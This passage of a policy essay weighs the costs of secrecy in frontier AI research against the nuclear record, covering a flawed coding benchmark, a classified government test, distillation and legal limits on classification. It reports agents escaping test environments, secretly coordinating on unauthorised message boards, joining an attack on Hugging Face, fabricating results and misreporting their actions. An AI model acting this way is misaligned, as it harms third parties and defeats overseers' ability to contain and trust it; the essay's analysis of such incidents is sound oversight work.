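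Critics doubt that the restrictions can keep the knowledge from other countries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research instead. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. But only Anthropic's cryptography research had stopped, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the company lost two-thirds of its lead.

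When IBM similarly kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, academics took about 16 years to find it. This time two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and everyone knows from the government's warning that there is something to find. Other capable developers may need much less time than the academics did. But the defenders may need only a short delay. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and Google has recommended that others finish by 2029.

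Once the old encryption methods are out of use, there will be less reason to hide how to break them. Some risk will remain because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Neither the companies nor the government has said when the findings will become public.

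## Are the same costs visible in frontier AI?

Companies began withholding most of their frontier methods only a few years ago, and the US government's classified tests are only months old, so there is much less evidence about the costs of secrecy in AI than in nuclear research. The evidence is also skewed, because outsiders usually learn of an AI company's hidden mistakes only when the company admits them or they harm somebody else, whereas historians can read declassified nuclear files.

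### Errors in a public coding test

Some of the best-documented errors in AI are in a test that anyone could inspect. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to fix the code. Automated checks hidden from the model then test whether the fix works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, an improved set of 500 problems, after having software engineers review 1,699 of the originals, with three engineers reviewing each problem. AI developers soon reported their scores on it whenever they released a new model.

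Outside researchers found that the checks accepted some wrong answers. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 fixes that had passed the original test and judged 12.75 per cent incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explained that the improved version could also accept wrong fixes, because it ran only the test files that programmers had changed when they first fixed the bug. A fix that broke something else could still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8 per cent of the passing fixes were wrong.

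*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stricter checks for about half the problems and found a larger error. The new checks rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had passed. The leading system dropped from first place to fifth, and its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

OpenAI's own audit found the opposite fault, that some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16 per cent of the full 500. Some checks, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the test by the research group Epoch AI, gives the group's own earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per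 cent and now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that its own models and those of Anthropic and Google could recite parts of some problems or their solutions. The problems came from public code that many companies use for training, so the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

Openness therefore both helped and harmed the test. Several groups with no special access found faults that the three reviewers of each problem had missed, though they took about a year and a half to show how serious the faults were. But public answers leaked into the models' training data, which is a good reason to keep some test questions secret.

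### What METR could find out

Outsiders need a company's help to investigate a model they cannot use. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

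OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. This access let them establish that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

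The visits also showed how much an investigation depends on the data investigators receive. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set. The researchers then substantially expanded and revised their report.

METR had called in July for investigators to have much broader access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI it got the interviews and most of the records. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. The agreed questions also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR could therefore explain much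 of what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had ended up with agents that behaved this way.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the work. It stood by its findings, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions during editing. JASON, the group of scientists with security clearances who review American weapons research, depends on its sponsors in a similar way.

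OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before the attack. If staff noticed this at the time but did not tell the people running the July test, the company repeated the Soviet failure before Chernobyl to pass on what the Leningrad accident had shown. But OpenAI may have discovered the earlier messages only afterwards. METR's investigation did not cover the May events, so its report does not settle the question.

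### Missing safeguards and a cancelled release

In late September two researchers at GovAI, a think tank, warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes one of them, Alan Chan, as saying that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that companies' published safety tests may not reflect how they use the models.

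OpenAI has admitted that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has admitted that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

Turning off safeguards can be reasonable in a hacking test, because the tester wants to measure the model's full capabilities. The mistake in these cases was relying on test environments that the agents could escape. Chan suggested that missing safeguards may have contributed to recent incidents, but did not say which ones. His point about published tests is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot compare those tests with a company's internal use.

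Companies also catch some faults themselves. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

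This is good evidence that internal review can stop a commercially important release. It is weaker evidence that review does so reliably, because the public hears about rejected models only if the company or a journalist reveals them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI's decision but objected to a private company making it.

Outsiders and insiders found different kinds of fault largely because they had access to different things. Outsiders found errors in a public test, and OpenAI's staff found errors in a model that only the company could run. No AI case here matches Oak Ridge, where a rule demonstrably kept staff from learning about a known danger they were exposed to. But the Hugging Face investigation shows that outsiders' conclusions can change substantially once they see more of the evidence.

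### Who checks the classified benchmark?

The government's test of AI hacking ability is classified, so outsiders cannot review it as they could the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. The paper argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

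In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, the congressional auditor whose reports on the X-ray laser gave the public some independent information about classified work. Congress could still request an audit of the AI tests, but the order doesn't guarantee one.

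Hickok also cites news reports that, days after the order, the administration asked the government's civilian testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the reports are correct, outsiders lost a source of information while the government was creating a secret one.

Smaller developers know even less about the procedure than the largest companies do. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework for reviewing models. The White House had shown it to selected companies but left out most smaller and open-source developers. A columnist at Semafor agreed that the secrecy does not inspire confidence, but suspected that the government did not yet have much of a method to hide.

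The critics base their case on the design of the process, since they have not identified a model that the NSA misjudged. They probably could not find one without access to the test. The order does require the NSA's director to consult other officials, and companies may learn enough about their own results to dispute them. Still, judging by SWE-bench Verified, the classified test probably has errors too. At least 16 per cent of the public test's problems were flawed even though three engineers had reviewed each one. Secrecy should keep the government's questions out of training data, but it also excludes the kind of people who found many of the public test's faults.

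### Repeated work

In the clearest example of rivals doing similar work in secret, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in internet cryptography. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses or how much effort they could have saved by cooperating. Even if they found the same weaknesses, some of the second company's work may have been useful, because an independent result can confirm the first.

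The time rivals take to catch up is a rough measure of how long unpublished methods stay exclusive. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

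This also puts a rough limit on how much secrecy helps closed developers against these rivals. If they would have been ahead anyway, and secrecy hardly slows them down, it accounts for at most four to seven months of their lead in this field. But the institute compared release dates, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. Rivals can also catch up by training on a closed model's answers, without working out how its developer built it.

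Repeating an experiment can take very little computing power or a great deal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the improvements with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and identifying those ideas takes much more computing power. If companies do not publish these failures, their rivals are likely to repeat some of them.

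The same safety problems recur at several companies. In May, according to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or fabricated results. That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Exchanging detailed warnings earlier might have prevented some of this, but the reports do not show that one company already had a solution the other lacked.

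METR's May report also shows that rivals can share some information without publishing it. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive private information. In the Second World War, controlled sharing may similarly have helped American research contractors avoid the drop in later invention that Gross found among other firms with secret patents. However, we can't tell from the shared incidents or the speed of catching up how many research hours AI companies have wasted, or which projects they never started.

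### Sharing models with allies

American law cut Britain off from nuclear weapons research in 1946, and the two countries did not resume full cooperation until 1958. Something similar but much briefer happened with AI in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not be able to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

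The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. It withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarized in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The administration and the companies did not immediately comment.

It is still unclear whether the unpublished American framework itself restricts sharing models with allied governments. The October reversal suggests that it does not currently stop companies from sharing them with Britain, but other allies may face different rules. Adam Conner, who raised the question in October, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the secrecy does not reassure allies. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but allies do have little way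 to predict what the government will allow next.

Another, more sweeping American restriction came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers. The department later allowed a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

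Britain's institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached the same conclusion in November and also found that Britain had too few controls on internal deployment. Some international cooperation has continued. In October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would share information on frontier AI risks and explore coordinated tests.

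These events are fairly good evidence that a government's restrictions can disrupt safety cooperation between allies. But the disruption came from a deliberate request and an export order, which would have had much the same effect if the framework had been public. The framework's secrecy added uncertainty about whether the access would last.

### What an inspector would need to see

Rival governments would need far more access to check each other's compliance with an agreement to restrict AI research. Scher's paper lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Its example is a 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

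At known AI companies, inspectors might need to examine research plans, code, records of experiments and employees' work devices. They would also want to test new models for unexplained improvements. At known data centres, they might review training code and data, and check whether anyone was asking AI models to do forbidden research. Companies now protect almost all of this information as trade secrets.

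Scher suggests that AI could do much of the checking and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation. As with the information barriers that engineers designed for nuclear warheads, both sides would have to trust the system. Inspectors would need to know that the AI carried out the right review every time and that nobody had tricked it. METR had a related problem at OpenAI, where the AI agents it used to analyse the records sometimes missed data and tended to interpret the behaviour of the agents they were investigating charitably.

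Scher thinks a secret data centre would be the hardest problem for inspectors. Scher knows of no way to find every small cluster of chips in the world, and a small cluster is enough for many experiments. People are easier to find. Perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, so whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could reveal some hidden projects. These projects would be harder to detect if AI took over most of the research, because they would then need few people who might report them.

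An agreement could also create new secrecy. Scher's list includes reviewing papers before publication and stopping dangerous methods from spreading, and it cites as a precedent the American rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created. Companies might therefore have to show inspectors much more than they do now while telling the public less.

Scher is uncertain how well any of this would work, and some of the tools do not yet exist. Scher's account usefully describes what secrecy would make difficult, but it does not show that secrecy has already prevented an agreement. The Baruch Plan is a reason for caution about blaming secrecy, because the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have failed to agree on controlling nuclear weapons in 1946 even if they had known more about each other's work.

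### Comparing the evidence

The last column of the table rates the AI evidence for each cost.

| Cost | Nuclear finding | AI evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected errors | Need-to-know blocked a safety warning at Oak Ridge, but many other errors had different causes | Outsiders found faults in a public coding test. METR learned more about the OpenAI incident as its access grew. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra itself | Good that outside checking finds errors; weak that secrecy has made them last longer |
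| Weakened peer review | Cleared scientists found the X-ray laser's faulty measurements, but some officials heard only the optimistic claims | The NSA's director both sets and applies a classified standard that outsiders cannot check | Weak, because critics have found no specific error in the benchmark |
| Repeated or prevented work | Longer patent secrecy reduced later invention at some firms | Two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses. Open-weight models caught up with closed ones on hacking in four to seven months | Weak, because neither measures how much work companies repeated or never began |
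| Harder international agreement | Secrecy made inspection harder, but conflicting interests often mattered more | American restrictions briefly disrupted British testing. Inspectors of AI research would need access to trade secrets | Moderate for cooperation between allies; untested for agreements between rivals |

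## Where does the nuclear comparison fail?

Most researchers who apply nuclear history to AI know that the two technologies differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works that make the comparison and found the same objections recurring: AI is software and hard to monitor, it advances much faster, private companies lead it, and governments don't agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison survives these objections because people mostly use it to borrow concepts, to learn what failed and to make ambitious proposals respectable. That defence is weaker when the comparison is used to estimate the costs of secrecy. A poor analogy can still supply a useful concept, but an estimate based on nuclear research applies to AI only if secrecy works in much the same way in both fields.

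### Secrets that belong to companies

Officials who classify research answer to Congress and its auditors, and citizens can sue them for records. Most of their secrets outside the nuclear category also have a set date for declassification. Companies face almost none of these limits, so their secrecy does more harm.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended heavily on redacted evidence, but readers can't check most of the reasons behind them. GAO left readers in a similar position over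 the X-ray laser's instrument, but no official will ever have to review whether Anthropic's redactions are still justified.

Competition between companies also makes repeated work more likely. General Groves could collect the Navy's blueprints once he wanted its enrichment method, but nobody at OpenAI can do the same with Anthropic's methods.

Company secrecy is less harmful than nuclear secrecy in two ways. A company can publish whenever it likes without going through a declassification office, as OpenAI did with its pretraining figures. Engineers also move between rival companies and take their general know-how with them, which hardly happened between the American and Soviet bomb programmes.

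### Released and internal models

More than a billion people use AI, and they find faults that no company would find alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears once in a million conversations and a company runs 10,000 test conversations. The company has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If 100 million people then each have one conversation with the released model, the fault will appear about 100 times. A company can therefore hide how it made a model and still learn about many of the model's errors. Nuclear weapons had no users of this kind, so secrecy about the methods behind a released model does less harm than nuclear secrecy did.

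But users mostly report faults they can see, so they may never complain about an answer that is wrong but convincing. They also often discover a fault by being harmed by it. Only the company's staff and invited evaluators can test an internal model, so the nuclear record is a better guide to internal deployment than to public products.

### Weights, chips and ideas

The Soviet Union had the American bomb design in 1945 but still needed four years to build plants and produce plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it at once on suitable chips. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who found no direct nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights.

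Chips are AI's closest equivalent to scarce nuclear material. Belfield argues that they are easier to control in one respect, because only one to three companies work at many steps of the AI supply chain. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a chip shortage does more to stop a rival from training a new model, or serving one to millions of people, than to stop a thief from running a few copies of a stolen one.

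Secrecy about weights is thus more valuable than secrecy about a bomb design, and it probably harms science less. Researchers can learn little by reading a trillion numbers, whereas a training method may fit in a few pages that others can criticise and improve. Keeping weights secret mainly hurts outside safety researchers, who experiment on models whose weights they can download.

This only helps if the protection works. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. Companies may have improved since.

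The benefit of keeping ideas secret depends on what drives progress in AI. If models improve mainly because companies use more computing power, a stolen idea helps a rival little, so hiding it achieves little. If a few ideas account for most of the improvement, a rival who stole them could catch up, but other researchers also lose more when those ideas are hidden.

### Checking results without seeing the method

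Outsiders can check some AI results without trusting the company that produced them. When a model writes a proof in a language that a computer can check, anyone with the proof and the checking program can confirm that each step follows. They don't need to know how the company trained the model or how many attempts failed. Similarly, a company that claimed it could factor enormous numbers, which would break much of today's encryption, could publish the factors and let people multiply them. Outsiders could not check Livermore's claim about the X-ray laser this way, because it depended on readings from an instrument they could not examine.

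Secrecy is less harmful in mathematics and some software, where a short calculation can verify a claim. The claims that matter most to safety, such as that a model won't deceive its users or escape from a test, can't be verified this way.

AI systems can also review secret work. They need no clearance and can read far more than a panel of experts, so a company could use thousands of them as reviewers without telling outsiders anything. But copies of one model probably share blind spots, and as the earlier formula showed, adding reviewers cannot fix that. Models from other companies might catch different flaws, but only if the developer gives a rival's system access to its secrets.

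Current models also seem weaker at the kind of judgement that review requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, AI reviewers probably reduce the harm from secrecy when a test can expose the error, as with bugs in code, and much less when the error is a badly chosen test or a mistaken assumption.

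### What speed does to a secret

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, measure progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete. They time each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over t months it therefore grows by a factor of

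$$2^{t/3.6}$$

A secret kept for one year spans 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold change. The table applies the same rate to some delays from earlier sections.

| Delay | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Government access to a model before its limited release, under the 2026 order | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 7 months | Security clearance of the American Physical Society's report on laser weapons | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
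| 12 months | A secret kept for one year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months | Correction of the X-ray laser measurements | 5 | 32 times |

Speed makes a given lead worth more. A developer three months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time were seven months, the same lead would be worth only 1.35 times. But speed magnifies the losses from secrecy equally. In the earlier calculation, secrecy adds d months to a lead by delaying the rival and subtracts s months by slowing the owner. It changes the ratio between their abilities by a factor of

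$$2^{(d-s)/3.6}$$

This is greater than one only when d is greater than s, whatever the doubling time. So fast progress makes the decision matter more, but it doesn't favour secrecy or openness.

Rapid progress in AI favours keeping secrets for only a short time. A training method that gave its owner an advantage a year ago may now be obsolete. Keeping it secret then protects little, but still stops outsiders from using it to understand how current models were developed. The 1970 task force's proposed limit of one to five years looks long for such methods. But AI progress doesn't make every secret obsolete. An attack on encryption, for example, stays dangerous until people replace the encryption.

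The pace of AI progress more clearly hurts outsiders' ability to correct errors. Researchers took about a year and a half to show how serious the faults in SWE-bench Verified were. At the current rate, models would be handling tasks 32 times as long by the end of a similar investigation, and its findings might describe systems that nobody used any more. To catch an error before task length doubles once, outsiders have less than four months to get access, do the work and persuade someone to act. METR managed this after the Hugging Face break-in, publishing its findings in August about an attack in July, but only because OpenAI gave it access.

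An unreleased AI model also gives its owner an advantage that a bomb did not, because it can help to build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. A developer that worked twice as fast as its rivals for six months would gain six months on them. At 1.3 times their speed, it would gain less than two months. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, though, and rivals also use AI in their research, so the real gain is probably smaller.

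Task length is also an imperfect measure of the stakes. Most of the tasks involve software, and Epoch AI cautions that work whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, nor are its developer's secrets necessarily worth ten times as much.

### How long AI secrets last

The gap between closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on the day its weights came out and looked for the first public closed model that had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November, matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) was 71 days behind,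 DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in hacking ability, close to the upper end of the British AI Security Institute's estimate.

These figures can understate how long a secret lasts, because a rival may match a result without learning the method behind it. One way to do this is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model,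 had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen model.

American agencies accused Chinese companies in September of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. Neither side offered a measurement. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

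Even so, rivals can learn from an AI product by querying it, which has no close nuclear equivalent and makes secrecy about methods less effective. This also gives companies a reason to keep a model internal, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. If a developer used a model privately for three months and an open-weight rival matched it three months after release, the developer would have had the capability six months before that rival. At the current doubling rate, six months is a factor of about 3.2, compared with 1.8 for the three months after release. Raschka's figures leave out the private lead because companies seldom say when a model first reached a given score.

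### The case for closure

Arguments for closing AI research usually depend on three premises. The first is that powerful models or the methods behind them could help people do great harm. This premise does not depend on the nuclear record. The attack on Hugging Face and the weaknesses that AI found in encryption are more relevant evidence than anything from the 1940s. But both concern computer security, so they are weak evidence of whether, for example, a published training method would help someone make a biological weapon.

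A second premise is that secrecy can keep these things from dangerous people for long enough to matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading laboratories were so poorly protected that China could take their most important algorithms, and later their weights. He wanted security strong enough to resist a state. The nuclear record supports him on how much damage a few spies can do. It is less useful for estimating how long better security would hold back an AI rival, because a rival that stole nothing could still learn from the released product. The evidence from AI suggests that rivals can match a released capability within months. The premise is much stronger for weights, since a rival cannot work them out independently.

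The third premise is that the leader would use its lead to be careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in a 2017 paper on openness in AI. He argued that if everyone shares their advances, competitors stay close, and a developer that stops to make its system safe may lose the race. Aschenbrenner likewise thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time for safety work. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues, using a model, also found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

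The weakest part of the case is that a lead leaves room for caution but doesn't guarantee it. The nuclear record offers little evidence that a leader would be cautious. The American government left known weapon safety problems unresolved for a decade, but it was competing with an equal at the time, so the example doesn't show what a clear leader would do. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one case of a company holding back under competition.

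Bostrom thought it desirable for outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and to supervise its plans and goals. His argument supports secrecy about what makes models more capable, but not about what a developer knows of their faults.

### The case against closure

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, argued in a 2025 essay that training the most advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A small group inside one company would have to judge whether its system was trustworthy while under pressure to stay ahead, and most of the people able to spot a mistake would not know the system existed. The group would also gain an alarming amount of power. His argument about review rests on how few people would be looking, so it does not need the nuclear record. The X-ray laser affair supports it only partly, since cleared scientists found that error themselves.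 Better AI reviewers may weaken this argument, but his concern about power would remain even if the group made no technical mistakes.

Toby Ord's argument depends much more on history. According to Hatz's summary, Ord's 2022 study of the atomic bomb concludes that even with security like that of Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Ord uses this to reject one plan, in which a developer delays safety work until it is about to build powerful AI, then relies on its lead for time to do it. The present gap of three to seven months supports him, and so do the speed figures, since a developer that used a three-month lead for safety work would have no lead left. But the earlier calculation of leads showed that secrecy can still be useful when a leak is likely.

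In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a race between governments to build AI far beyond human ability. They argue that if such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. They also argue that a race would make losing control of the system more likely and would endanger democracy by concentrating power in whoever ran the project. Despite its title's reference to the Manhattan Project, the paper rests its argument mainly on states' incentives. The nuclear record supports part of the argument, since Soviet secrecy led Americans to overestimate Soviet forces and build more of their own.

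Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar judgement about an American national project, a scenario they base partly on Aschenbrenner. They think it would centralise control over safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous AI. They rate its risk of misuse as low, but its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They rate misuse and loss of control as high risks under the present light regulation of private companies, so in their view state secrecy would solve only one of those two problems. These ratings are the uncalculated opinions of researchers who want the world to be able to halt AI development.

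Barnett and Scher also describe a situation in which perfect secrecy would be dangerous. Countries might hold back from building overwhelmingly powerful AI because each could sabotage the other's project. For this to work, security would have to keep out terrorists but still let rival governments see each other's progress. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, however, teams that know how far their competitors have got take more risks, because they know when they are about to lose. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether governments want to win or only to avoid losing, and neither the nuclear record nor the short history of AI settles that.

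### Could the United States classify AI research?

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over the most advanced AI work. The Atomic Energy Act shows how Congress could make research secret, but courts might not let it treat AI the same way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal obstacles, chiefly the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Courts presume that a government order forbidding publication, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and showing that the material is classified is not enough.

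Only one court has directly considered the born secret doctrine. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the judge agreed. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information. No higher court had yet decided whether the doctrine was constitutional, so the ruling binds no other court.

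In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court held that his code was a form of speech. An appeals court treated code that people read and discuss differently from code that only instructs a machine, and the Supreme Court never heard the case. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. University research would have the strongest protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. Weights would then be easier to restrict legally than ideas, which roughly matches the division suggested by the harms of secrecy.

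Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government would struggle to prove the damage needed to justify a ban on publication, because AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to the bomb's. The events of 2026 strengthen the government's case for banning publication of an attack on encryption still in use, but they would do much less to justify a ban on publishing a general method for training models.

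Mark and Scher think a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research, if the standards were clear, decisions were prompt, applicants could go to court and the government had to justify any refusal. Congress would probably have to pass a new law first, and agencies might write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. If Congress made the present voluntary framework compulsory, the framework's classified thresholds would be hard to reconcile with the need for clear standards.

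These limits matter only when somebody wants to publish and the government objects. A company that agrees to keep quiet, as several reportedly did about cryptography in 2026, has no reason to sue. The First Amendment may protect an AI researcher who wants to publish a discovery, but it gives the public no right to see what the researcher's employer withholds.

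## How can AI research be protected and still be checked by outsiders?

Outsiders can check secret work only if some of them get access or some of the information comes out. Since 1943, American institutions have tried several ways to do this, most of which now have a counterpart in AI.

### Free discussion inside the laboratory

Oppenheimer persuaded General Groves to allow a colloquium at Los Alamos that was closed to outsiders. From 1943, scientific staff met there weekly to hear about and discuss problems from across the laboratory. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, thought the rules were still far too strict. He resigned after about six weeks and wrote that the security policy upset him more than anything else.

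The laboratory's success is weak evidence that the colloquium helped, because Los Alamos also had exceptional scientists and almost unlimited money. Better evidence comes from the summer of 1944, when measurements by Emilio Segrè's group ruled out the planned design for a plutonium bomb and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different one within weeks. People who had known only their own tasks would probably have taken longer to switch. But spies at Los Alamos passed the new design to Moscow.

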